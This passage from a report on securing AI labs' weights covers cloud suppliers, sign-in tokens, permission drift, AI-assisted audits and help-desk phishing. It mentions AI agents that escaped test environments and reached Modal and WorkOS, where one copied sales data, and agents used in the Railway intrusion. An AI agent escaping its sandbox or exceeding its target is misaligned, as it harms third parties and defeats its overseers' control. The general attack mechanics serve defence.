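| Sign-in service | The identity provider | Rarely | From its own account | Settings only |
| Key storage | The cloud provider | No | From its own account | Settings, or use its own |
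| Control plane | The cloud provider | No | From its own account | Settings only |
| Hypervisor | The cloud provider | A few open-source parts | From inside its own virtual machines | No |
| Servers and firmware | The cloud provider | Rarely | Partly, if it rents whole machines | No |
| Buildings and staff | The cloud provider | No code to read | By inspection, if the contract allows it | No |

The division also determines who could have prevented a break-in. In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test reached Modal Labs, a cloud company that runs AI programs for its customers. Modal's chief technology officer told Fortune (2026) that the agents had exploited a security gap in a customer's code and that Modal's systems had no flaw. If so, the customer could have found the gap with an ordinary code audit, and Modal could not have fixed it for them.

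### How a sign-in token works

An identity provider checks who a user is and confirms that identity to other systems. For example, when an engineer wants to open the storage service that holds a lab's weights, the provider confirms the engineer's identity to that service.

1. The storage service sends the engineer to the identity provider, which checks a password and a second factor, such as a security key.
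2. The identity provider writes a token, a short text that names the engineer, the organization, the service and an expiry time. It signs the token with a private key.
3. The engineer's browser passes the token to the storage service, which checks the signature with the matching public key and opens the files.

The storage service never receives the employee's password and relies only on the token from the identity provider. An attacker who steals the provider's private signing key can forge a valid-looking token for any employee. An attacker who copies an existing token can usually use it until it expires, because most services accept a token from whoever presents it. Both attacks work without breaking any of the lab's software, and a second login factor doesn't stop them because the service leaves that check to the identity provider.

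### Forged tokens at Microsoft

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, linked the group to China in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

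The group had obtained a private signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft should have retired the key in 2021, but it replaced such keys by hand and had stopped doing so after a replacement caused a major outage. Its systems still accepted the old key in 2023.

The key was only for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook addresses, so it shouldn't have opened a government mailbox. But Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one list. The programmers of the business email service assumed that a shared library checked which kind of key had signed a token. It didn't, so the service accepted tokens for government officials' accounts even though a consumer key had signed them.

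An AI audit might well have caught the missing check, which was a coding mistake, but only Microsoft had the code. Nobody has established how the key was stolen, so it is unclear whether an audit would have prevented the theft. Microsoft suggested in September 2023 that the key had leaked through a crash dump, but said in March 2024 that it had never found a crash dump containing the key.

Two years later, the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw (CVE-2025-55241) in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service for organizations, that he could have used against almost any of its customers. Microsoft's own services used "actor tokens" to act on behalf of users. As the newsletter *Issue 281* explains, an old interface failed to check which customer a token came from, so a token issued to one organization worked at any other. An attacker could have impersonated another organization's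 administrators and then given themselves access to whatever those administrators controlled.

Microsoft fixed the flaw within days of Mollema's report in July 2025 and said it had found no sign that anyone had used it. Customers didn't have to install anything, which is an advantage over firmware such as MegaRAC.

Mollema had no access to Microsoft's source code and worked from his own test accounts. A lab could have a model probe its identity provider the same way, as long as the lab followed the provider's rules for outside researchers.

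### Stolen tokens

In 2023, attackers stole session tokens from the customer support system of Okta, an identity provider. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google account on a work laptop and saved the password for a support-system account to that Google account. Okta considers this the most likely way the attackers got the password. In the support system, the attackers found recordings of browser sessions that customers had uploaded so Okta could diagnose problems. Some contained live session tokens, which the attackers used to take over sessions at five customers.

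Okta's estimates of the damage kept changing. It first said the breach had affected about 184 customers, or roughly 1% of the total, according to Insurance Journal (2023). It then lowered the count to 134 customers whose files the attackers had accessed. Weeks later, after repeating the attackers' steps by hand, it found that they had also downloaded a much larger report, which contained users' names and email addresses according to Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023). A customer relying on the first estimate might have wrongly thought it was safe.

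Tokens from OpenAI's discussion forum gave outsiders access to private code. Another company, Discourse, hosted the forum. In July 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron found a bug in how Discourse processed image files. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write an attack, but the attack didn't work. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and the researchers had a working attack by the next day, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried in Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI*.

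The server held sign-in tokens for forum users, including some OpenAI employees, and these tokens also worked on ChatGPT. Through one employee's ChatGPT account, the researchers could read files in a private repository. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the *Journal* that the repository holds algorithmic secrets but probably not model weights. The researchers suggested a harmless change to a documentation file as proof, then stopped. OpenAI says its records show only "limited reads" of repository information and code changes.

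Discourse fixed the image bug on the day the researchers reported it. But the bug wouldn't have exposed OpenAI's code if the forum's tokens had worked only on the forum. OpenAI couldn't patch Discourse's hosted service, but it set the tokens' permissions and could have limited what a thief could do with them. It has since narrowed those permissions.

Companies also create tokens that let one program act inside another without a password, usually through a system called OAuth. In August 2025, attackers stole such tokens from Salesloft, which makes the Drift chatbot, and used them to copy records that hundreds of companies kept in Salesforce, a database for sales and customer support. Cloudflare (2025) found 104 of its own access tokens in the text of its stolen support cases. The attackers finished copying Cloudflare's data six days before Cloudflare learned of the breach.

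The same method worked again in June 2026 at Klue, which sells information about business competitors. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) reports that the attackers stole tokens for connections to Salesforce, Google Drive, Slack and several other services. They then used the Salesforce tokens to copy customers' records in bulk.

One employee can create this kind of link without the company buying anything. Context.ai, which makes AI office software, says the web-hosting company Vercel wasn't its customer, but a Vercel employee had connected its tool to a work Google account. An attacker stole the token for that connection, took over the account, and read some Vercel customers' environment variables. These are settings that programs load at startup, and they often include passwords. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) says the attacker could read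 only variables not marked as sensitive.

### Data that suppliers already hold

Attackers can steal a lab's data from a supplier without a token for the lab's own systems. OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how developers used its API website. In November 2025, Mixpanel discovered that attackers had broken in with the help of a phishing text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025). An audit of OpenAI's code could not have prevented the breach, because it happened in Mixpanel's systems.

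The stolen data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details. ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for 'swift move' in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* reports that the attackers didn't get passwords, payment details or identity documents. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) at first described the victims as API users. In December, OpenAI added that the victims also included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the developer site.

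Names and email addresses make phishing messages more convincing. OpenAI could have reduced the harm by sending Mixpanel an anonymous number for each user, since an analytics company can count clicks without knowing who made them. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began a wider review of its suppliers.

WorkOS sells the login systems that other software companies build into their products, and it has advertised OpenAI as a customer. In October 2026, an AI agent copied data from one of WorkOS's internal sales applications. A security researcher had been testing ARTEX, an open-source tool in which AI agents plan and carry out attacks. WorkOS said the researcher's agent escaped its test environment and reached WorkOS by accident, according to a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). An outside investigator matched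 the researcher's records to WorkOS's logs, but nobody has published how the agent escaped.

The internal application was reachable from the internet and accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own computers. It also did not limit how much data a user could request. menow.fr's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS* dates the first confirmed access to 25 October and both the mass download and its discovery to 30 October. An employee noticed the unusually heavy use only after the agent had finished.

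The agent took business contacts, account histories, product usage data and summaries of customer communications. WorkOS says the breach was confined to its sales and support systems (Origo, *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre*, 2026), which would mean the agent didn't reach the login service. Neither Help Net Security nor menow.fr names an affected customer, so it isn't clear whether any records concerned an AI company. The researcher reports having deleted the data and shared it with nobody.

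An AI audit of WorkOS's code might have found the predictable credential, and WorkOS has started using ARTEX on its own internet-facing systems. Its customers could not have audited that code or run ARTEX on those systems without its permission.

One stolen key can also affect several companies. The coding company Cursor had given a key to Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses. An attacker obtained that key and copied records of coding sessions from storage that the two companies shared. Some records contained passwords or other credentials, which gave the attacker access to more of Cursor's internal tools. The attacker eventually used a stolen credential to place a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code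 Extension* (2026) reports that up to 5,000 users may have received it. The extension had Anthropic's name on it, but the attack apparently didn't involve Anthropic's systems.

### Bigger security teams and bigger targets

A lab might reasonably answer that Amazon, Google and Microsoft defend their clouds better than it could defend its own. They have far more security staff than any lab that rents from them. All three belong to Project Glasswing, as Zemlin notes, and Google and Microsoft already use AI to find flaws in their own software. It isn't clear how much of the code behind their cloud and sign-in services this work covers, but a provider that audits these services meets all three conditions.

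Smaller hosts have had a much worse record recently. In October 2026, attackers hit several platforms that developers use to build and run AI programs, including Zeabur, which listed seven employees. Zeabur decided to close after two breaches in three months exposed more than 321,000 accounts, according to Cybernews' *Vibe coding platform Zeabur collapses after back-to-back breaches expose 3.2M records* (2026). Zeabur thinks credentials stolen in the first breach may have made the second possible.

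A large provider can still have poor security. The Cyber Safety Review Board called the Storm-0558 intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. In May 2026, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, announced that someone had copied its internal repositories. WSO2's *Unauthorized access to GitHub's internal repositories* (2026) quotes GitHub as saying that the attacker's claim of about 3,800 repositories broadly matched its findings. GitHub had no evidence of harm to customer information stored outside those repositories.

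A capable model makes stolen source code more useful to an attacker. At Railway, another cloud platform, attackers used a zero-day to get internal credentials, then copied some of the company's source code and studied it to find another way in. Inc. Russia reports that they used AI agents in the attack, and that Railway's engineers spent about 26 hours trying to keep up with them. Railway's customers couldn't audit the stolen code themselves because they had no access to it.

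Large providers also concentrate risk. A single signing key at Microsoft gave access to mailboxes at 22 organizations, and the Entra ID flaw could have affected far more. A customer can also depend on a provider it never chose, and this dependence is easy to overlook. WorkOS's *Elevated API Errors* (2025) reported that an outage in Amazon's cloud on 20 October 2025, which was not an attack, disrupted WorkOS's service. As a result, a product called Onsite lost its login page, according to Onsite's *Previous incidents* (2025).

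Hosting many valuable customers together can put a lab's own secrets at greater risk. A state might not use a rare zero-day or years of work on one AI company, but it might do so on a provider that also hosts governments, banks and two other AI labs. Renting from one of the largest providers therefore probably reduces the risk from criminals more than the risk from states. Building their own cloud would still be a poor choice for most labs, because they would have to write and defend the same layers with fewer people.

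### What a customer can do

The lab can hold its own encryption keys on hardware that the provider doesn't control. The provider then has to request a key before it can decrypt the weights, and the lab can refuse. Railway encrypted its customers' environment variables but kept the credentials needed to decrypt them, and attackers who breached Railway reached both. The breach exposed up to 1.85% of Railway's workspaces, or about 100,000.

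A lab that holds its own encryption keys protects its files better in storage than in use. GPUs normally need the weights unencrypted, so someone who controls a running server can copy them from memory. Holding the keys also may not stop an attacker with a forged token, because a storage service will request the key and decrypt the file for anyone it takes to be an authorized user. And if the lab's key hardware fails, no server can load the model.

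Dedicated hardware keeps other customers off the lab's machines. In 2024, Wiz researchers showed the risk of sharing machines by uploading malicious models to Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP's AI service. They broke out of the containers meant to isolate customers and reached other people's models and data (TechTarget, *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers*, 2024). A lab's large training cluster may already have a whole building to itself. But the control plane is usually still shared, and dedicated machines don't help if the attacker comes through the host.

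In October 2026, an intruder broke into the cloud company that hosted Fireworks AI's research machines and used that access to run unauthorized programs on them, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. Inc. Russia lists model weights among the data that Fireworks says was exposed. But TechRadar links incomplete models to an earlier break-in that used stolen employee credentials, so the weights may not have leaked through the host.

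A lab can also make stolen tokens harder to use. Okta was a Drift customer in 2025, and the attackers tried to use its stolen tokens. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* says the attempt failed because of Okta's controls. Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses, which meant routing all its employees through a private network. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* says many cloud services don't offer this setting. It also recommends DPoP, a method that ties a token to a secret key held by the program using it, so a copied token is useless without that key. DPoP wouldn't stop a thief who had the identity provider's signing key, because they could create a new token tied to a key of their own. The address restriction might still stop the thief if the service enforces it separately.

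Independent logs can reveal a break-in that the provider has missed. The US State Department discovered Storm-0558 because it had paid Microsoft extra for detailed email logs and had written its own alert. In November 2026, the low-cost cloud service Rackspace Spot learned of an intrusion from a customer a day after it began, according to TechRadar's *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach* (2026). The cloud platform Northflank gave all its customers access to audit logs only after attackers used keys stored on the platform, as menow.fr's *Des clés API d'IA utilisées sans autorisation* reports.

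A lab should copy such logs to a system that an intruder at the provider can't alter, where an AI agent could look for unusual activity. Some attacks leave no logs to copy, as in the Entra ID case, where the old interface kept no record of what an impostor read. So the lab also needs records from machines it controls, such as a gateway that every request for the weights must pass through. The gateway can also cap how much data leaves in a day, which would slow down even a thief with a perfectly forged token.

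A lab's contract can give it some access to information about its provider's security. Large providers usually offer customers certificates and auditors' reports, not source code. Amazon, for example, published a 2023 review in which the security firm NCC Group examined the design of its Nitro servers, which Amazon says its own staff can't log in to. European banks can get more, because EU rules require their contracts for critical technology services to include rights of inspection and audit. A lab that spends billions of dollars with one provider should be able to negotiate similar rights, along with a deadline for reporting breaches and evidence that the provider audits its sign-in code.

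Audit rights don't let a lab repair what an inspection finds. The lab can press the provider for a fix or leave. OpenAI could drop Mixpanel quickly, but moving a training cluster out of a provider's data centre could take many months, and the lab would have to find another provider with enough free GPUs.

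## Cloud misconfiguration and permissions that drift

A lab that rents its servers still chooses its own settings and permissions. A misconfiguration is a setting or permission that opens access nobody intended, and it can expose the lab's data even if the provider's software has no flaws. Rungta (2024) describes how AWS, Amazon's cloud, replaced the engine that decides whether to allow each request. The new engine is formally verified, meaning that mathematical proofs back its correctness, but it still applies customers' rules as written, including mistaken ones.

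### How two harmless permissions open a path

A cloud permission states who may do what to which resource. The "who" is often a role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a particular job. Large organizations also divide their cloud into accounts with separate administrators, so that a mistake in one account doesn't affect the rest. A lab might keep its model weights in one account and run its safety tests in another.

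AWS decides whether to allow a request by combining several kinds of policy. An identity policy belongs to a role and lists what the role may do. A resource policy belongs to a resource, such as a storage folder, and lists who may use it. Organization-wide policies limit the permissions anyone in an account can have, and a rule that explicitly denies access overrides every rule that allows it. When a role in one account requests a file in another, the policies in both accounts must allow it, as Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*. The file's owner can grant access to that specific role or to the role's whole account, in which case that account's administrators decide who can use the file.

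Suppose the tests account has a role called log-reader for a program that collects test results. An engineer lets log-reader read "any storage", because all the storage in that account holds logs. A month later, the weights team wants the tests account to load a new model. The team doesn't know which role will load it, so it trusts the whole account.

| | The weights folder trusts no other account | The weights folder trusts the tests account |
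|---|---|---|
| Log-reader has no storage permission | Refused | Refused |
| Log-reader may read any storage | Refused | Allowed |

Log-reader can now copy the weights, although nobody has changed its permissions since they were harmless. A reviewer who saw only one of the two policies would find little wrong with it. The policies may also have different owners and sit in different repositories. Even AWS's documentation was wrong about some combinations. Barnett and colleagues compared it with the real engine on about 1,500 test cases and found two kinds of case it didn't cover. AWS has since corrected the documentation.

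Permissions can also combine within one account. Someone allowed to start a server and attach any role to it can attach an administrator's role and use the server to act as an administrator. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, studied 789 applications built for AWS's serverless platform, which runs short pieces of code on demand. They compared the permissions each application's developers had declared with what its code does. Nearly half of the applications had permissions they didn't need, and 18.8% had unneeded permissions that an attacker could use to gain more.

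The average application in the study had about 419 permissions and needed fewer than two. Wildcards inflate this average, because a single asterisk can grant every action on a service. The applications came from public repositories, so the figures are weak evidence of how careful AI labs are. But the study shows that reading code can uncover excess permissions when developers declare them in files next to the code.

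### Grants that never reach the configuration files

Many companies describe their cloud in configuration files and use a tool such as Terraform to make the live cloud match. An auditing agent can read these files like any other code, but its conclusions apply to the live cloud only while it matches the files. *RIVA* (2026) lists emergency interventions, quick manual fixes and automated scaling among the causes of divergence. Live permissions can also gradually diverge from those the organization meant to grant, which is called policy drift.

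For example, a training run fails overnight, and an engineer uses the cloud provider's web console to give herself full access to the weights storage so she can fix it. An audit of the configuration files misses the grant because it was never recorded there, and four months later her account can still copy the weights.

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, asked a major cloud provider why engineers bypass the files. During an outage, engineers need a fix at once. When they tune performance, clicking a button is much easier than writing and deploying code for every trial. They also turn on extra logging while debugging and forget to record it. Terraform can detect changes to a resource it manages, and its next run may reverse them, but it can't detect a resource that someone created without it. If the engineer edited an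 existing policy, the next run might remove her access, but if she created a new role, Terraform would not detect it.

Permissions can change without anyone at the lab doing anything. Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe how, in December 2021, AWS changed a policy it maintains for its support service and accidentally gave the service permission to read stored files. AWS had meant the service to see only information about the files. Cloud companies also split broad permissions into narrower ones over time, and old policies tend to keep the broad version.

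Departing staff leave permissions behind too. A lab may disable an engineer's login on her last day but overlook an access key she created for a script. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* describes a tool that lists keys, passwords and permissions nobody has used within a chosen period. The tool would list the engineer's key if the script had stopped running, but not if the script still used it every night.

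AI agents can help find drift if they have records of what changed. Yang and colleagues built NSync, a system that reads the cloud's log of changes, works out what the engineer was trying to do and updates the configuration files. They tested it on 372 changes they had introduced into five real projects. NSync got up to 97% right within three attempts, and 80% on the first. However, it treats the live change as intended. Unless a reviewer objected, it could write the engineer's leftover access to the weights into the official files, where the access would look approved.

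Reviewers also stop paying attention when every change triggers the same alert. *Demo* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) proposes rating each change by the type of resource and setting it affects. Across more than 150 sets of AWS configuration files, this cut alerts by 73% and kept 94% of the changes that mattered for security. Anyone who read only the filtered list would have missed the other 6%.

### Anthropic's configuration and packaging errors

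In March 2026, anyone could download close to 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files without logging in, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*. They included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos and details of a private retreat for chief executives. Anthropic kept the files in its website's content management system (CMS), which made every upload public unless someone marked it private. Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said the files didn't involve customer data or its core infrastructure. It closed public access after *Fortune* contacted it.

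An audit of Anthropic's code would not have found the exposed files, because the publishing system came from another company and worked as designed. Sending the system a request without logging in would have revealed them straight away.

Five days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code. The npm release included a source map, a debugging file that links a compressed program to its readable original. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), the source map pointed to a full copy of the code in Anthropic's cloud storage, which anyone could download. Much like the leak in the log-reader example, this one required two weaknesses: the source map revealed the address, and the storage didn't require a login. Within hours, people had copied about 512,000 lines of code to other sites.

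Anthropic called the leak a packaging issue and "not a security breach", and said it exposed no customer data or credentials. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the weights didn't leak either, and that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025. The leaked code has the original names and comments, which make it easier to see how the tool defends against malicious instructions than it was from the compressed code. Some developers argued that little had changed because anyone could already extract the compressed code.

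An AI audit could have prevented this leak, because a project's own files control what goes into its package. InfoQ notes that Bun, the software Claude Code runs on, creates source maps unless developers turn them off, and that one command lists a package's contents before release. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said the team had made a mistake in a manual step. DevOps Daily's *Claude Code Source Leaked via npm Source Maps* quotes his remedy as "more automation and claude checking the results".

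A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that provides environments for testing models, left some test machines connected to the internet when they should have been sealed off, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest resulting incidents happened in April 2026, but neither company noticed the connection until Anthropic reviewed its test records in late July.

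### What proof tools can and cannot decide

Cloud companies have tools that can prove facts about access policies. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, introduced one called Zelkova, which turns an AWS policy into a logical formula. If a policy has allow rules A₁, A₂ and so on, and deny rules D₁, D₂ and so on, it permits a request r when

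(A₁(r) or A₂(r) or …) and not (D₁(r) or D₂(r) or …)

To check whether a folder is open to the public, Zelkova passes this formula to a solver, a program that looks for a request from a stranger that would make the formula true. The solver either finds such a request or proves that none exists. Testing a few thousand sample requests can't give the same assurance, because the number of possible requests is practically unlimited.

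Access policies can be hard to read even when short. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (Backes et al.) gives an example with three rules. One allows requests from networks A and B, another allows requests from organization 2, and the third denies requests from network B unless they come from organization 1. Together they admit everyone on network A, only organization 1 on network B, and organization 2 from anywhere except network B. Backes et al. built a tool that summarizes who has access, so the policy's owner can compare the summary with what they intended.

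Zelkova handles one policy at a time, which isn't enough for the log-reader example. The weights folder's policy doesn't name log-reader, so on its own it appears to refuse the request. The real engine allows it because the folder trusts the account, and the account passes that trust on to log-reader. Barnett and colleagues' newer tool checks the folder's policy twice, once for the role and once for its account. If no rule denies the request, the engine permits it when

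log-reader's policy allows it and (the folder trusts log-reader or the folder trusts the tests account)

The tool gave the same answer as the real engine on all of roughly 1,500 test cases, and it answered 99% of a million real queries within 0.35 seconds each. Amazon uses it internally to list everyone who could reach sensitive customer data, and in 2025 was building versions for customers. A lab with such a tool could check each proposed policy before it took effect and catch one that would let log-reader reach the weights.

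*SkyEye* (2025) says that commercial products for checking cloud settings detect single faults well, such as an overly broad policy, but often can't follow a chain of several steps. Labs that use more than one cloud may also have uneven protection. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) notes that researchers had paid little attention to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, compared with AWS.

None of these tools can determine which access the lab intended. AWS's analyser reports every resource it finds shared outside an account and leaves the user to judge whether the sharing is intended and safe. In rare cases where the analyser can't determine whether a policy gives outsiders access, it reports the policy anyway, according to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*. With Anthropic's exposed drafts, a tool might have proved that strangers could read the website's files.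 But Anthropic meant most of those files to be public, and the settings didn't distinguish the drafts from files such as logos. An unused administrator account is also ambiguous, because the lab may be keeping it for emergencies.

Language models can help people turn their intentions into rules. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) tested how well models translate help-desk-style requests into network access rules. A few of the most capable models got more than 95% right, but many others struggled. Even at 95%, one request in 20 would produce a wrong rule. In the proposed system, a person decides whether to apply each rule.

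Recording why someone has access would also help. If the engineer's 2 a.m. grant came with the note "restore training run, remove on Sunday", an agent could flag it on Monday without guessing what she meant.

A proof about policies also doesn't cover the programs that use the permissions those policies grant. A web service might have proper permission to read the weights but send them to anyone who asks. Someone has to examine the service itself, or try to get in through it, to find such a mistake.

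### AI agents in a live copy of the system

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, spent two weeks in 2026 using AI to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* compares three methods. AISI tested a staging copy of the platform, which ran on AWS and held no real data. It assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine and wanted other people's data or credentials.

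In one method, AISI gave a commercial coding agent the platform's source code and asked for a security review. This method took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical". An engineer who knew the code found that many of these problems were less serious than the model had rated them, or impossible to exploit. Some were compromises that AISI had made on purpose, and others were already prevented by another part of the code. Sorting the reports took so much of the most experienced engineers' time that this method became the most labour-intensive.

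AISI also ran an autonomous agent inside the staging copy and told it to reach information that a researcher shouldn't see. Separately, a security researcher worked with a coding agent, approving each action and following the best leads by hand. Both methods uncovered a mistake in how the platform isolated its users. An ordinary user could chain five steps to reach other users' programs and data without the victims doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

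One model found the path for less than £150 in usage fees, and fees for the whole project came to less than £1,000. Neither figure includes staff time. AISI doesn't say how many flaws each method found, and nobody knows how many they all missed, so the case study can't show how thorough live testing is, but it is strong evidence that AI can find misconfigurations that people overlook. AISI had defined its platform in Python code, which the source-code review could cover, yet AISI credits the five-step path only to the two methods that worked on the running system.

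The autonomous agent's activity triggered no security alerts in one basic commercial system. AISI's more advanced monitoring, which scans the cloud and has sensors on individual machines, flagged repeated attempts to take on other credentials and some unexpected network traffic. A lab with only basic monitoring could miss an attacker using the same model.

A companion study, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, suggests that reading code can still catch many configuration mistakes. Over a month, nine UK government organizations used AI to scan their public repositories and made 407 findings for £13,000 in usage fees, or about £32 each. Teams already knew about some of them and had protections in place. They fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

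The study's most notable finding was a workflow setting similar to the one behind the TanStack attack. An outsider could make the project's build machine run their commands by posting a specially written comment on a proposed code change. GitHub's approval step for newcomers didn't apply because the comment started the workflow. The build machine held access tokens that an attacker might have used to take over more of the repository.

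One government team reduced false alarms by having AI agents challenge one another's findings, as Cloudflare does. An agent downgraded one finding after discovering that a backup mechanism already limited the harm. AISI's simpler source-code review had raised false alarms because it overlooked protections like this.

Together, the two studies show that AI can find many cloud misconfigurations and drifted permissions, and that it misses them mainly when it only reads code. It misses fewer when it can test live systems, but the lab must then give an AI agent access to sensitive systems.

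### Giving the agent access

A staging copy limits the damage an agent can do, but it may hide policy drift. If the lab builds the copy from its configuration files, the copy won't include the engineer's 2 a.m. grant or her former colleague's access key. AISI says its findings applied equally to its production platform, but a lab whose staging and production systems have drifted apart can't assume the same, so it has to examine production as well.

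Read-only access to production settings and logs is a reasonable place to start. An agent with this access can trace a path from log-reader to the weights but doesn't have permission to follow it, so it can't be certain that the path works. The lab also has to guard the agent's report like any other list of unfixed flaws.

An agent that tests the path needs working credentials, and it might copy secrets into its own records or change something that a training run depends on. It might also go beyond its target, as the escaped agent that reached WorkOS did. To reduce these risks, the lab can issue credentials that expire after the test and place a dummy file beside the real weights for the agent to find. A person can approve each action, as AISI's researcher did, though this makes the test slower and more expensive. Before starting, the lab should try to reach the internet from the agent's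 machine to confirm that the connection is closed.

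## Deceived help desks and stolen credentials

An attacker who logs in as an engineer gets all the access the lab has given that engineer. The login page receives the right password and authentication code, the identity provider issues a genuine token, and the storage service opens the files. Every program works as intended, so an audit of the code would find nothing to fix.

*Cybercrime Observations from the Frontlines* (ElAhdan, McWhirt and colleagues, 2025) describes a long campaign against Salesforce customers. In every observed case, the attackers manipulated people rather than exploiting a flaw in Salesforce's software.

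Much of this manipulation now happens by phone. In voice phishing, a caller talks someone into revealing a password or granting access. Hurley, in *How one telecom company handled phone phishing and a CEO faker*, reports that the security firm Mandiant traced 11% of intrusions in 2025 to voice phishing and 6% to email phishing. CrowdStrike, another security firm, found that voice phishing incidents doubled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Verizon (2026) reports that fake calls and text messages succeed 40% more often than phishing emails.

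### How a help-desk deception works

Some attackers phone the help desk and pretend to be an employee. Suppose an attacker wants access to a researcher's account at a lab. Her job title and manager's name are on a networking site, and her date of birth is in data from an old breach. The attacker calls in her name, claims to have lost her phone while travelling, and asks for a new login. If the help desk worker accepts those details as proof of identity, they remove her old second factor and let the attacker register a different phone. The attacker can then log in as the researcher.

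Other callers pretend to be the help desk and phone an employee. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned of such a campaign in October 2026, according to NetNewsLedger's *Canadian cyber agency warns of active help desk voice phishing campaign* (2026). The caller says the employee must urgently change a password or switch to a passkey, a newer kind of login. The employee opens a fake login page with the company's branding, which immediately passes everything she types to the real service, so the attacker gets a working session before her one-time code expires. Passkeys are one of the best defences against this attack, so companies switching to them should expect callers to use the switch as an excuse.

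The attacker then registers another login device, deletes the security notices that would warn the employee, and runs a script that copies mailboxes and shared files. IntelFusions' *Fake IT callers steal data from hospitals and law firms* (2026) describes attackers reaching this stage within minutes of the call. The company's staff may first learn of the theft from the attackers, in a Microsoft Teams message with a link to a negotiation site.

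In the cases that Cisco's incident responders handled in the third quarter of 2026, callers posing as IT help desk staff seem to have had little more than names, email addresses and a general idea of how IT support works, according to Help Net Security's *Fake IT help desk callers got by on little more than names* (2026). The callers tried employees at every level, so a lab that gave its best protection only to executives and administrators would leave many potential targets exposed.

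### MGM, Marks and Spencer, and Salesforce's customers

In September 2023, a social engineering attack on the casino company MGM Resorts disrupted card payments and casino operations in Las Vegas. MGM put the cost at more than $100 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The best-known detail is the attackers' boast that a ten-minute call to the help desk was enough. The Executive Brief's *Pink’s fake help desk calls show how one phone call can crack enterprise security* repeats this as a reported detail.

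The attack on the British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) is better documented, because its chairman, Archie Norman, answered MPs' questions about it. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), he describes "sophisticated impersonation" by someone who had a real individual's details. The attackers got in on 17 April 2025, and M&S noticed two days later. It shut down many of its own systems to contain the attack and estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance.

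Norman said the break-in also involved a third party, but he didn't mention a help desk. King's College London's *How M&S responds to its cyber attack could have a serious impact* says the attackers seem to have persuaded a contractor's support desk to reset an administrator's password. If so, M&S's own support staff could have followed every rule without preventing the reset.

M&S had tripled its security staff to 80 over the previous two or three years. But 50,000 people worked on its systems, and Norman said an attacker had to get lucky with only one of them. AI labs have far fewer people, though they also use contractors and outside support.

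The Salesforce campaign began in October 2024, according to the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025). People posing as IT support phoned customer service staff and said they needed to close a ticket. Some asked for passwords and login codes. Others guided employees to Salesforce's real settings page and had them approve a malicious app, often an altered copy of Salesforce's tool for moving data in bulk.

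Salesforce then issued the app an access token. The app no longer needed the employee's password or second factor, so a password reset didn't lock it out. Its activity also looked like that of a trusted program. ElAhdan and colleagues add that the attackers used stolen passwords to move on to victims' Okta and Microsoft 365 accounts. Some victims received no extortion demand until months later.

Google, the parent company of a frontier developer, was among the victims. It disclosed in August 2025 that the attackers had copied small businesses' contact details from one of its Salesforce databases. No frontier developer appears to have reported a more serious break-in through a deceived help desk, but IntelFusions lists high technology among the industries that callers often impersonated in autumn 2026.

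### Why a stolen session skips the second factor

A thief who copies a session token doesn't need the password or the second factor, because the real user has already passed those checks.

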